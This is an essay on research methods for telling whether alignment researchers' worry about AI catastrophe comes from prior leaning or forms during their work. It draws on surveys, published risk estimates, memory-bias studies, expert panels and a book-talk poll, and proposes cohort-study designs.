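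Surveys of people closer to alignment have mostly asked about careers. In 2020 the foundation Open Phil surveyed 217 people who were doing, or might do, work aimed at humanity's long-term future, and asked for their "origin story". Their median age when they first came across effective altruism or related ideas was 20, and more than a quarter were 18 or younger. The median year was 2015. These figures cover a broader set of ideas than the arguments for AI catastrophe. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, explains that the foundation focused on people who had probably been influenced fairly recently, so we can learn little from the sample about the field's veterans.

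The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by one of its grantmakers, reports that 329 people listed the four most important influences on their career. A university group appeared on 25% of the lists, the careers charity 80,000 Hours on 20%, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, on 11%. The essay warns that the foundation found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that run such programmes. It adds that respondents may have been more likely to think of projects the foundation funded because they knew it was running the survey.

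Even a perfect version of this survey would leave the main question open, because something can influence a person's career without changing their beliefs. A university group might persuade an unworried student that AI is dangerous, or it might tell a student who was already frightened where to apply for a job. Both would list the group among their four influences, though only the first changed his mind about the risk.

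For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who are the right people to ask about changes in belief. They asked about demographics, personality and opinions on alignment, which describe the field as it is now. A survey of remembered change would also have to ask the same people how high they thought the risk was when they first heard about it and when they entered the field.

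### Histories that documents can date

A few people have published their views more than once, so the history of their views doesn't depend on memory. Paul Christiano has one of the longest records. He had been working on alignment for years when AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019, and the Alignment Newsletter, written by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, summarises his views at that time. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the probabilities he published in April 2023. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto and a podcast interview. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first lecture at length, and the interview is *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

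| Date | What Christiano estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost to AI risk | About 10% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover, including one further down the line | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same ten years | 46% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
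| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

No two rows measure the same thing, so the top row and the coin flip don't show that Christiano's estimate quintupled. His estimates from April 2023 alone range from 20% to 46%, depending on the event. The 2019 and 2023 figures might even reflect the same opinion. If he thought that a takeover would destroy a little under half of the future's value, a 22% chance of takeover would reduce the future's expected value by about 10%.

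The later change looks real. He gives about a 50% chance of takeover within three years at full speed. If his overall estimate of takeover were still 22%, he would have to think full speed at most 44% likely, and even 44% would require no risk otherwise. But Wells reports that he told his Toronto audience the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments slammed on the brakes. His overall estimate has almost certainly gone up, and he also expects the danger much sooner. He told Patel that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become a severe one over the next six to 12 months.

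Christiano's views changed while he was on the job, but the job may not have caused the change. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), his reasons include the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. People outside his job could read about these too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people rethinking their forecasts after METR's report, including Patel, a podcaster who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive isn't the same as estimating the risk, but some of Christiano's change is probably part of a wider shift in opinion.

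Joe Carlsmith's estimate also rose. In April 2021 Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, released a report in which he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he added a sentence to the abstract saying that his estimate was now above 10%, without giving a reason. He was already working on AI risk when his estimate changed, but he assessed the danger rather than working to make AI systems safe, so he was not an alignment researcher in the strict sense.

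His 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes a problem that affects many of these histories. People accept the arguments in the abstract and expect AI to become much more capable, yet they become more frightened when a more capable system arrives. A consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her estimate will move. If she puts the risk at 5% today, but thinks the next generation of AI is equally likely to move her to 15% or 3%, her estimate should already be 9%, the average of the two. A rise that a researcher could have predicted is therefore partly the correction of an old mistake. It still counts as change on the job, but the new system provided less evidence than the size of the rise suggests.

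*My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes an increase that came mostly from something other than new evidence. The writer starts with an estimate based on a personal reading of the arguments, now 42.22%, and discounts it to reach an overall figure of 17.42%. The writer's previous method reduced the estimate by more than a factor of ten, which would have turned 42% into about 4%. Someone could therefore go from 4% to 17% without learning anything about AI, by trusting their own reasoning more. An interviewer who asked only for the overall figure would record this as a major change of mind about AI risk.

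Alex Turner moved in the other direction. He wrote his doctorate on alignment, and in 2021 he and several colleagues published a mathematical paper called *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In March 2024 he posted an essay called *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*. It criticizes, among others, the argument that training will probably produce a scheming AI because there are more ways to be a schemer than to be honest. Turner wrote that he had undone the increases in worry that such arguments had caused him, and was now more optimistic. He added that he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy. His views also changed after he entered the field, but he attributed the change to re-examining old arguments rather than to a new observation. He gave no before-and-after probabilities, so the size of the change is unknown.

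In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without extra work by people worried about the long-term future. He expected researchers to notice problems in advance and fix them, since nobody wants to build a misaligned AI. When he summarised the interview for the Alignment Newsletter about five months later, he still broadly agreed with what he had said, and explained that no major opposing evidence had come up. Five months is a short time, but records like this are scarce because few people have any reason to check whether they still hold their earlier views.

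The same interviews included Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, who found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing. He thought there was about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests. He supported safety work anyway, because some organisations were trying hard to build AGI and the field wasn't doing the careful engineering that safe systems would need. Someone can evidently enter alignment even if the arguments haven't persuaded them that catastrophe is likely.

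AI Impacts had picked these researchers for their relative optimism. A commenter objected that calling them optimistic could mislead, because several still seemed to put the risk at roughly 10%. That is twice the median among AI authors in 2023, although the questions differed. AI Impacts also noticed that many of the researchers' reasons for optimism weren't technical. They rested on beliefs about how AI researchers will respond to broken systems, or about whether progress comes in small steps, which an economist or sociologist might judge better. Years of experiments on AI models may give a researcher little new evidence on such questions.

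Fear may have mattered even less to others. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, says that AI researchers eventually became interested in alignment because its methods made large language models more useful. If so, these researchers may have started alignment work with about the same risk estimates as colleagues who did not take it up. Any gap that opened later would then come from beliefs changing on the job.

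A data scientist in Finland left an unusually full record of studying the arguments about AI risk and remaining unconvinced. She was already building AI systems for a living when members of her local effective altruism group told her about the topic. In 2019 she borrowed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book on the subject, but gave up on it. She finished it in 2021. That year is a better date for her first exposure to the arguments, because by then she could say which parts of the reasoning she rejected. She told a group chat that the book had made her take AI risk "way less seriously", partly because of a passage about aliens in other universes.

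She next read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which partly revived her worry. She wrote that the subject was not "random nonsense", though it still seemed far from anything technically relevant. She then took a course on AI safety. In 2022 she still had no settled opinion, but she could explain why it was wrong to assume that a superintelligent system would pick up human values as a by-product of its intelligence. She hadn't entered the field by then, so she belongs in a comparison group of people who encountered the arguments and continued with other work. Without the chat messages, she might have remembered steady doubt throughout those years and forgotten that her worry fell and then partly recovered.

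### Routes into the field that rest on memory

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* also tells the stories of several people now in the field. Its author admits to partly cherry-picking them, and used the AI model Claude to summarise most of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and began safety research in 2022. He could have changed his mind several times in those seven years, and a study that began when he entered the field would miss any such changes.

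Max Nadeau, who now helps to fund technical safety research, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that somebody should make sure it went well. He did not know that anyone was working on this. Of the group, he comes closest to having formed his views entirely before encountering the field. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and nearly took a job in finance. He instead did three safety internships to gather information, and says they gave him a visceral sense that something big was happening. If the internships count as entering the field, much of his conviction came after he entered it.

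Adam Kaufman's route is harder to classify. He knew from an early age that superintelligence would be scary, but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. At university he joined a reading group on AI safety, and he grew more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved. If an interviewer asked whether he was worried as a boy, he might well say yes, but if asked how likely he had thought a catastrophe was in his lifetime, he would say something close to zero. Whether a study counted him as already inclined to worry about AI would therefore depend on which question it asked.

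### What memory does to the answers

The political scientist Gregory Markus tested memories of this sort in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986). A panel of Americans gave their views on political issues in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also tried to recall their 1973 views. The views they recalled were generally closer to their 1982 views than to their actual 1973 answers. People seem to start from what they think now and assume that they have always thought roughly that.

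If alignment researchers do the same, those who have become more worried will remember being worried earlier than they were, and their accounts will make the field look more self-selected than it is. For example, the invented alignment researchers from before averaged 12% at first exposure and 35% now, and an invented comparison group might have gone from 8% to 15%. If everyone remembers their old view as halfway between what it was and what they think now, the alignment researchers will remember 23.5% and the others 11.5%. They will then report a gap of 12 points at first exposure, when it was actually 4.

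| Part of the 20-point gap (invented) | True | As remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Prior leaning | 4 | 12 |
| Opened between first exposure and entry | 12 | 6 |
| Opened after entry | 4 | 2 |

For any date, if memory pulls both groups towards the present by the same fraction *w*:

**remembered gap = true gap then + w × (gap now − true gap then)**

A fraction of one half is only an example. The pull is probably stronger for older memories, so it would distort recalled estimates from first exposure more than those from entry. It may also be stronger for risk estimates than for political opinions, because most people didn't put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe when they first heard of it. Many respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey described even their current estimates as uncertain or unstable.

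The Finnish data scientist may have run into this error. Puzzled that the books hadn't convinced her, she asked people around her what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was along the lines of "I always knew it was important and interesting", which was why they had started reading. A truly self-selected group would say this, but so would converts whose memories worked like those of Markus's panel. When she asked participants in her course who had a background in machine learning, however, all three who replied named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence, which suggests persuasion rather than self-selection.

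Memory can also exaggerate change when people have a reason to believe something changed them. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who took a course in study skills. Afterwards, the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look more effective than it was. A researcher who credits a fellowship or a book with changing her life may likewise remember her old self as more complacent than she was. The 2023 survey of career influences is vulnerable to this error because it asks people to name what shaped them.

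So the direction of the error depends partly on the story a person tells. Someone who says "I always knew" was probably persuaded to some extent, while someone who credits a book with changing everything probably leaned that way already. For researchers with no such story, the error that Markus found seems more likely, in which case a survey of them would overstate self-selection.

### Which histories people publish

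A researcher whose estimate of the risk has stayed at 10% for eight years has little to write about, so published accounts can overrepresent sharp changes of mind. Suppose that 20 of 200 alignment researchers have changed their minds sharply, and that 10 of them publish an account, as do 6 of the other 180. Sharp changes would then make up 10% of the field's histories but 63% of the published ones. News coverage adds to the skew, because a resignation gets more attention than staying in the same job. The best-known changes of mind about AI risk are those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became alarmed late in distinguished careers outside alignment.

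Doubters have other reasons to keep quiet. The Finnish data scientist was afraid that readers would think less of her for disliking *Superintelligence*, or refuse to work with her if she later chose alignment. Around enthusiasts, she noticed, she found herself using the right slang and talking about AI safety as something "we" should work on. The opinions she expressed changed during these discussions, but what she actually believed did not. She also thought she would be happier if she could press a button and be convinced. People under this kind of pressure may overstate how far they have been persuaded, and may soften any doubts they publish.

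Interviews can reach people who don't publish, but only if the interviewer looks for them. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on 17 interviews with safety experts, which its author conducted because many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* warns that its interviewees are not a random sample and that survivorship bias matters, because it leaves out people who tried to enter the field and failed or lost interest.

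### How to run the interviews

A study of remembered change could avoid much of this trouble with a procedure like the following.

1. Draw names at random from staff lists and from the past rosters of training programmes, and pursue people who have never written about their views as hard as those who have. Do the same for a comparison group of AI researchers. Neither an employer nor a funder should run the interviews, and the interviewer should promise confidentiality.
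2. Begin with an open question, as Open Phil did when it asked for an origin story. If the interviewer starts with a list of famous books, people will remember the books.
3. Establish first exposure, entry and the present separately. People can often date a belief by what else was going on, such as a course, a house move or the release of ChatGPT. "When could you first have explained the argument to someone else?" is a better question about first exposure than "When did you first hear of AI risk?"
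4. Ask for a risk estimate at each date, always for the same event with the same deadline. Christiano's record shows what happens otherwise. Accept "I had no view" as an answer, and don't press for a number that never existed.
5. For each change, ask what the person had read or observed, and what they concluded from it. Then ask whether they had expected to see it, and whether they changed their opinion of AI or only how far they trusted their own reasoning.
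6. Ask about movements in the opposite direction too. Someone who went from 5% to 30% may have spent a year at 2% along the way.
7. Only then ask for dated writing, such as emails, chat messages, private notes or old applications. If people look at it first, their answers no longer test their memory.

Dated documents have their own bias, because people write for an audience. An applicant for an alignment grant has good reason to sound worried, while a student may have good reason to hide any worry from a sceptical supervisor. A message to a friend is probably better evidence of what someone believed at the time.

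Comparing memories with documents, for the researchers who can produce them, gives an estimate of *w* that can be used to correct the memories of those who can't. Suppose memories in the first group are 60% of the way from the old view to the present one. A researcher without documents says her estimate is 30% now and was 20% at first exposure. If her memory works the same way, her original estimate was (20 − 0.6 × 30) ÷ 0.4, or 5%.

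This correction is too sensitive to small memory errors to use for one person. If she had remembered 18%, the result would have been zero, and if she had remembered 22%, it would have been 10%. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out in an average over a hundred people. The error from a wrong value of *w* would not cancel out, and *w* could be wrong because people who keep their old emails may have better memories than people who delete them. It would be sensible to repeat the calculation with values of *w* from perhaps 0.3 to 0.7, and to report a split between prior leaning and persuasion only if it holds across that range.

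## Following the same people and counting those who leave

A panel records each person's risk estimate at the time, so a researcher who says 12% in 2026 and 30% in 2029 doesn't have to remember her earlier estimate. A panel also shows what came first. If it measures everyone's worry in January and later records who read a book about AI risk in the spring, it can show whether the readers were already more worried than other people. According to *Longitudinal Surveys* (2015), a handbook chapter, interviewing the same people over time gives "greater causal leverage" than a one-off survey. But a panel doesn't rule out a common cause of the reading and any later worry, such as a frightening new AI model.

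### Why new samples each year are not a panel

Repeating a survey with new people tracks a profession's average, which can change without anyone changing their mind. For example, 100 researchers might put the risk at 10% in both 2020 and 2026. If 200 newcomers who have always put it at 25% join them in between, the average doubles to 20%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. But mostly different people answered the two surveys, so the figures don't show how many researchers changed their minds.

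Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used both methods. In 2019 they surveyed a new sample of AI researchers and also wrote to all 352 people who had answered a similar survey in 2016. Between the old sample and the new one, the year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among the people who answered both times, it moved from 2062 to 2076. The new sample was given a slightly easier definition of human-level AI, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may explain the rest, because only 49 people gave answers that Zhang and colleagues could match, and the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

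Both surveys also asked for the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, which is close to a risk estimate. Zhang and colleagues pooled the returning researchers' answers to this question with those of the new sample, so the paper doesn't show whether anyone had become more worried.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as the first continuous panel of AI experts. A total of 339 experts answered its first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. LEAP also includes 60 "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the public. Members receive a survey of five or six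 questions roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years.

The institute first repeated a question in April and May 2026, about nine months after asking it for the first time. The question concerned AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

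| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters across the two surveys. About three-quarters of participants moved by one level or less, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A new sample in 2026 would have shown the modest rise in the averages but not how much people moved in both directions.

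In these figures, whether working on AI appears to make people expect more from it depends on the comparison group. The experts' average rose by 0.13 more than the public's but by 0.19 less than the superforecasters'. Neither group is an obvious guide to how the experts' views would have changed if they had worked on something else.

This scale counts good effects as well as bad ones, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a higher risk estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and to 85 if it progresses slowly. Someone who moves from level 8 to level 9 may have become more hopeful, more frightened or both.

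LEAP came closest to a risk estimate in May and June 2026, when it asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A disaster of that size needn't cause extinction, and people could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying. The answers would still be a useful baseline if the institute repeated the question, but the question doesn't appear in its report on the next survey, which closed in July 2026.

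A repeat survey could also show why somebody's worry had grown. For example, an expert who gives the median answers puts the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If we ignore speeds in between and she thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If a year of surprising AI models raises her chance of rapid progress to 50%, her overall estimate becomes 6%, although she considers rapid AI no more dangerous than before. An alignment researcher's estimate might instead rise because her experiments went badly. Asking both how likely rapid progress is and how dangerous AI would be at each speed would distinguish the two cases.

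The published results don't separate alignment researchers from other members. An alignment researcher at a company counts as industry, and one at a university as computer science. Murphy and colleagues' closest label is affiliation with effective altruism, which they apply to anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, but also to anyone who publicly supports the movement or whose employer has ever had funding ties to it. They made the label broad to get an upper limit on the movement's presence.

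The institute knows where LEAP's members work, so it could create a separate group for alignment researchers, though the group might be small. It would have more trouble observing people as they enter the field. LEAP recruits established people, who had 12 years of experience on average, and few of them are likely to start careers in alignment while the panel runs. LEAP is better suited to showing how views change outside the field.

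### How a panel can mislead

People with the effective altruism label were 14% of those invited to join LEAP but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. When Murphy and colleagues gave this group's answers less weight to correct for the imbalance, the overall results hardly changed. But the first three surveys were mostly about AI's abilities and uses. Answers about catastrophe might be more sensitive to the imbalance, since concern about catastrophe is part of what the label indicates.

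Some people also stop answering, and Kern, Weiss and Kolb (2019) call selective nonresponse one of the most severe threats to the quality of panel data. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first month and the second, then by 4% in the third. At most 399 experts and superforecasters could have completed the first survey, so the 264 in the later comparison may leave out as many as a third of them. In the small panel run by Zhang and colleagues, 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so people with early forecasts probably dropped out at a higher rate.

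Taking part can also change what people think, a problem that survey researchers call panel conditioning. A LEAP member who answers every survey for a year will make about sixty forecasts about AI and write down reasons for them. Members can also compare their forecasts with other people's in the institute's reports. For an economist who had never thought much about AI catastrophe, this might be a first exposure to the idea. The economist's views would then be a poor guide to those of people outside the field who aren't surveyed every month.

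### When everyone becomes more worried

Events in 2026 make it hard to attribute a researcher's growing worry to alignment work. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included people who lead alignment work at Google and Meta, but also the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whose job is to make AI more capable. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating AI systems' capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the pace kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions.

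Common drift may therefore account for part of any rise in alignment researchers' worry over those months, but the statement doesn't measure that drift. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, which someone with a risk estimate of 5% could reasonably want. Some signatories may have held the same views for years before there was a statement to sign.

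Outsiders also follow the news. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey on catastrophe closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. LEAP members might have answered differently a week later. Any study that compares alignment researchers with other people should therefore survey both groups in the same weeks.

Suppose people who enter alignment put the risk at 25% on average when they start and at 33% two years later, while the average in a comparison group of other AI researchers goes from 12% to 17% over the same period. The entrants' average rose by 8 points and the comparison group's by 5, so 5 of the 8 points look like drift shared by both groups and 3 are particular to the entrants.

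The job can be credited with those 3 points only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody entered the field. That assumption fails if people join while their worry is already rising. Suppose that two years before the entrants started, they were at 17% and the comparison group was at 9%. The entrants then rose by 8 points before taking the job and the comparison group by 3, so the gap widened by 5 points in those two years. If that trend had continued, the gap would have widened by another 5 points without the job. It widened by only 3, which would suggest that the job made people slightly less worried.

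We can't be sure that the earlier trend would have continued. Someone who spends two years deciding whether to change careers may do most of her worrying before she decides. But if a study begins two years before the first day of work, we can at least check whether the groups were already moving apart, which we can't do if it begins on that day.

The assumption can also fail when both groups see the same evidence and interpret it in the same way. If a piece of news is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the world is heading for catastrophe as when it isn't, the standard rule for updating probabilities multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by 1.5. A person at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) moves to 33% (1 to 2), and a person at 12% moves to 17%. These are the changes in the example. Both groups' odds rose by the same factor, so the entrants' extra 3 points could be due entirely to their higher starting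 point rather than to the job.

### Who leaves, and where they go

The average risk estimate among alignment researchers can rise without anyone changing their mind if the less worried ones leave. Suppose 100 people enter the field with an average estimate of 25%, and 20 of them, who average 10%, leave within two years. The average for the 80 who stay is then (100 × 25 − 20 × 10) ÷ 80 = 28.75%, nearly 4 points higher than the original average.

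The size of the effect depends on how many people leave and how different they are:

**change caused by exits = (share who leave ÷ share who stay) × (average of all entrants − average of those who leave)**

In the example this is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (25 − 10), or 3.75 points. If the 20 leavers had instead averaged 50%, the change would be −6.25 points, and the remaining 80 would average 18.75%. The field would look less worried because its most worried members had left. If both kinds of exit happen at once, they can cancel out. For example, if ten people at 10% and ten at 40% leave, the average stays at 25% even though the field has lost a fifth of its members.

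Some people leave AI companies because they are more worried than their employers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports his complaint that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving superintelligence because it considered itself the only responsible company. He also thought the industry hadn't grasped what was at stake.

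But leaving a company isn't the same as leaving the field. Coxon had already left OpenAI and gone on to do AI research at Anthropic. An alignment researcher who resigns from a company and continues the same work at a university or a charity is still in the field. One who resigns to campaign for a ban on superintelligence has left the field, at least as defined here, but is as worried as ever. And a researcher who moves from an alignment team to a product team has left the field without changing employer.

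A researcher who concludes that the danger is exaggerated and switches to improving a chatbot rarely makes the news and has no reason to issue a warning, so public resignations probably overrepresent worried leavers. Public resignations may also be too few to change the average much. If a field of 1,000 people with an average estimate of 30% loses five people who average 60%, the average falls by only 0.15 percentage points. Somebody would have to trace the people who left quietly to find out whether departures raise or lower the average.

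Common drift and selective exit usually occur together, so the table combines the two examples. It keeps the comparison group's rise from 12% to 17% and the 100 entrants' rise from 25% to 33%, but divides the entrants into those who stay and those who leave.

| Average risk estimate (invented) | At entry | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 80 entrants who stay | 28.75% | 38% |
| 20 entrants who leave | 10% | 13% |
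| All 100 entrants | 25% | 33% |
| Comparison group | 12% | 17% |

Of the 13-point rise from the original intake (25%) to the field's present members (38%), 5 points are drift shared with the comparison group, 5 come from the departure of less worried people, and 3 are particular to the entrants. An investigator who compared only these two percentages might attribute all 13 points to two years of alignment work. Following individuals but losing touch with everyone who leaves would only partly solve the problem. The 80 who stayed rose by 9.25 points, so subtracting the comparison group's 5 would leave 4.25 points instead of 3.

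### A cohort study of people entering the field

A cohort study could replace those invented numbers with real ones by following a group of people from before they enter the field, whether or not they stay. Applicants to alignment fellowships are a practical group to start with, because many of them are about to enter the field or give up on it. These fellowships train newcomers for a few months, often through a mentored research project.

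The study should ask every applicant for a risk estimate before the fellowship announces its decisions. An organisation with no role in admissions should collect the answers and keep them from the selectors, because applicants might otherwise exaggerate their worry to seem committed. It should then survey everyone again each year, including people who turned down a place, quit halfway through or took unrelated jobs. It should also follow rejected applicants, as some will enter the field by another route, though comparing them with accepted applicants raises other problems. The main comparison group could be doctoral students in machine learning who never applied, surveyed in the same weeks.

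The question's deadline should be a calendar year, such as 2100, because "the next ten years" would cover a different decade in each survey. Participants should also say how likely they think rapid AI progress is and how dangerous they think it would be, so that investigators can tell whether people have come to expect AI sooner or to fear it more. The surveys should record each person's employer and main work separately, because either can change without the other.

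Many people's risk estimates are unstable, so the study should ask some applicants for theirs twice within a few weeks. If someone says 10% and then 20% two weeks later, the same change over a year is weak evidence that their view has changed. Investigators could survey a random quarter of participants only at the start and end of the study to check whether repeated questioning changes people's views. The study should offer to pay people who have lost interest to answer a single question by text message, because even a brief answer from them is more useful than more detail from enthusiasts.

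To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group who are still answering after two years. This assumes that individual changes over two years vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, so most people's changes fall within about 15 points of their group's average. With only 100 entrants and 100 people in the comparison group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points either way, so a measured difference of 3 points could reflect a true one anywhere from −1 to 7. Several fellowships would probably have to combine their applicants to recruit enough people.

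Even a study of this size would miss much of how people's beliefs formed, because most people who apply for an alignment fellowship have already heard the arguments about AI risk. It would measure change on the job and perhaps the last few months of persuasion before entry. To measure what people were inclined to believe before they heard the arguments, a study would have to start with people who had never considered the question, such as first-year computer science students. If one in 200 of them eventually entered alignment, the study would have to recruit 20,000 to follow 100 future researchers.

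No alignment fellowship appears to have published risk estimates for the same applicants before the programme and in the years after it. Figures on how many alumni found jobs in the field describe careers, not beliefs. An average from the last day alone would combine what the fellows believed when they applied with anything they learned later. Even a rise between application and the last day would need a comparison group, because outside events could also have changed the fellows' estimates. Fellows who started in June 2026 and finished in September, for example, would have lived through the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation. A programme that already has an application form and an alumni survey could begin collecting the data by adding the same question about risk to both.

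## Measuring what exposure to the arguments does

Investigators can present people with the arguments for AI catastrophe and ask for their risk estimates before and after, so the date of exposure is known. They have done this with a book-talk audience, members of the public, AI researchers and skilled forecasters. The exposures lasted from a few minutes to several months.

### A book talk at Harvard

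On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

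About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys and could be matched. Each person ticked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Kestin and Soares converted the ranges to midpoints, and the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 ticked the same range both times.

| Heard or read about the subject before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
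|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one attendee who had heard nothing before also moved up. The fall among the self-described experts is weak evidence, since two people each choosing the next lower range would produce it.

The pattern across the other rows is clearer, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People just alarmed by the talk might well have decided that they had known little beforehand, much as the students in Conway and Ross's experiment lowered their ratings of their old study skills. That could explain some of the difference between newcomers and the well-read.

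The well-read attendees had arrived with roughly the same estimates as the newcomers. If a first hearing permanently added 12 points, people who first heard the arguments years ago should have arrived with higher estimates. The effect may fade, or the well-read may also have read good replies to the arguments. Another possibility is that the newcomers were unusually worried for people who had barely heard of the subject, since they chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. By the end of the evening, people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher estimates.

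The figures can also go into the identity for splitting a gap. AI authors gave a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey, so the audience was 34.3 points above them on arrival and 40.7 points above them on leaving:

**40.7 = 34.3 + 6.4**

By this calculation, 84% of the audience's extra worry was present before the event, and 16% appeared afterward. This illustrates the method but is not an estimate for alignment researchers, who were at most a handful of the attendees. A quarter of the matched attendees worked outside science, and 15% had retired. The attendees' question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. If the AI authors' figure had risen to 25% since 2023, the gap before the event would have been 25.5 points instead of 34.3.

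When they arrived, 73 of the 89 attendees had already heard or read at least a moderate amount about the arguments. The 34.3 points therefore combine prior leaning with any effect of earlier books, podcasts and friends.

The average rise of 6.4 points is hard to attribute to the talk alone, because no control group heard a talk on another subject. Some people may change their answer just because they are asked twice. Others may have felt that it would be rude or obtuse to listen to the arguments and then report no change. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure without removing it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if none of them had changed their answers, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would have been 4.4 points. Soares also had an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the paper.

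### Arguments on a page

Reading the arguments has a smaller and less predictable effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. It asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one argument for worrying, and asked again.

In the first round, where counterarguments appeared beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 points.

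So in this poll, whether the arguments made people more or less worried depended on what else was on the page. Outside experiments, people usually hear the arguments along with someone's objections, and may first hear them from a sceptical colleague.

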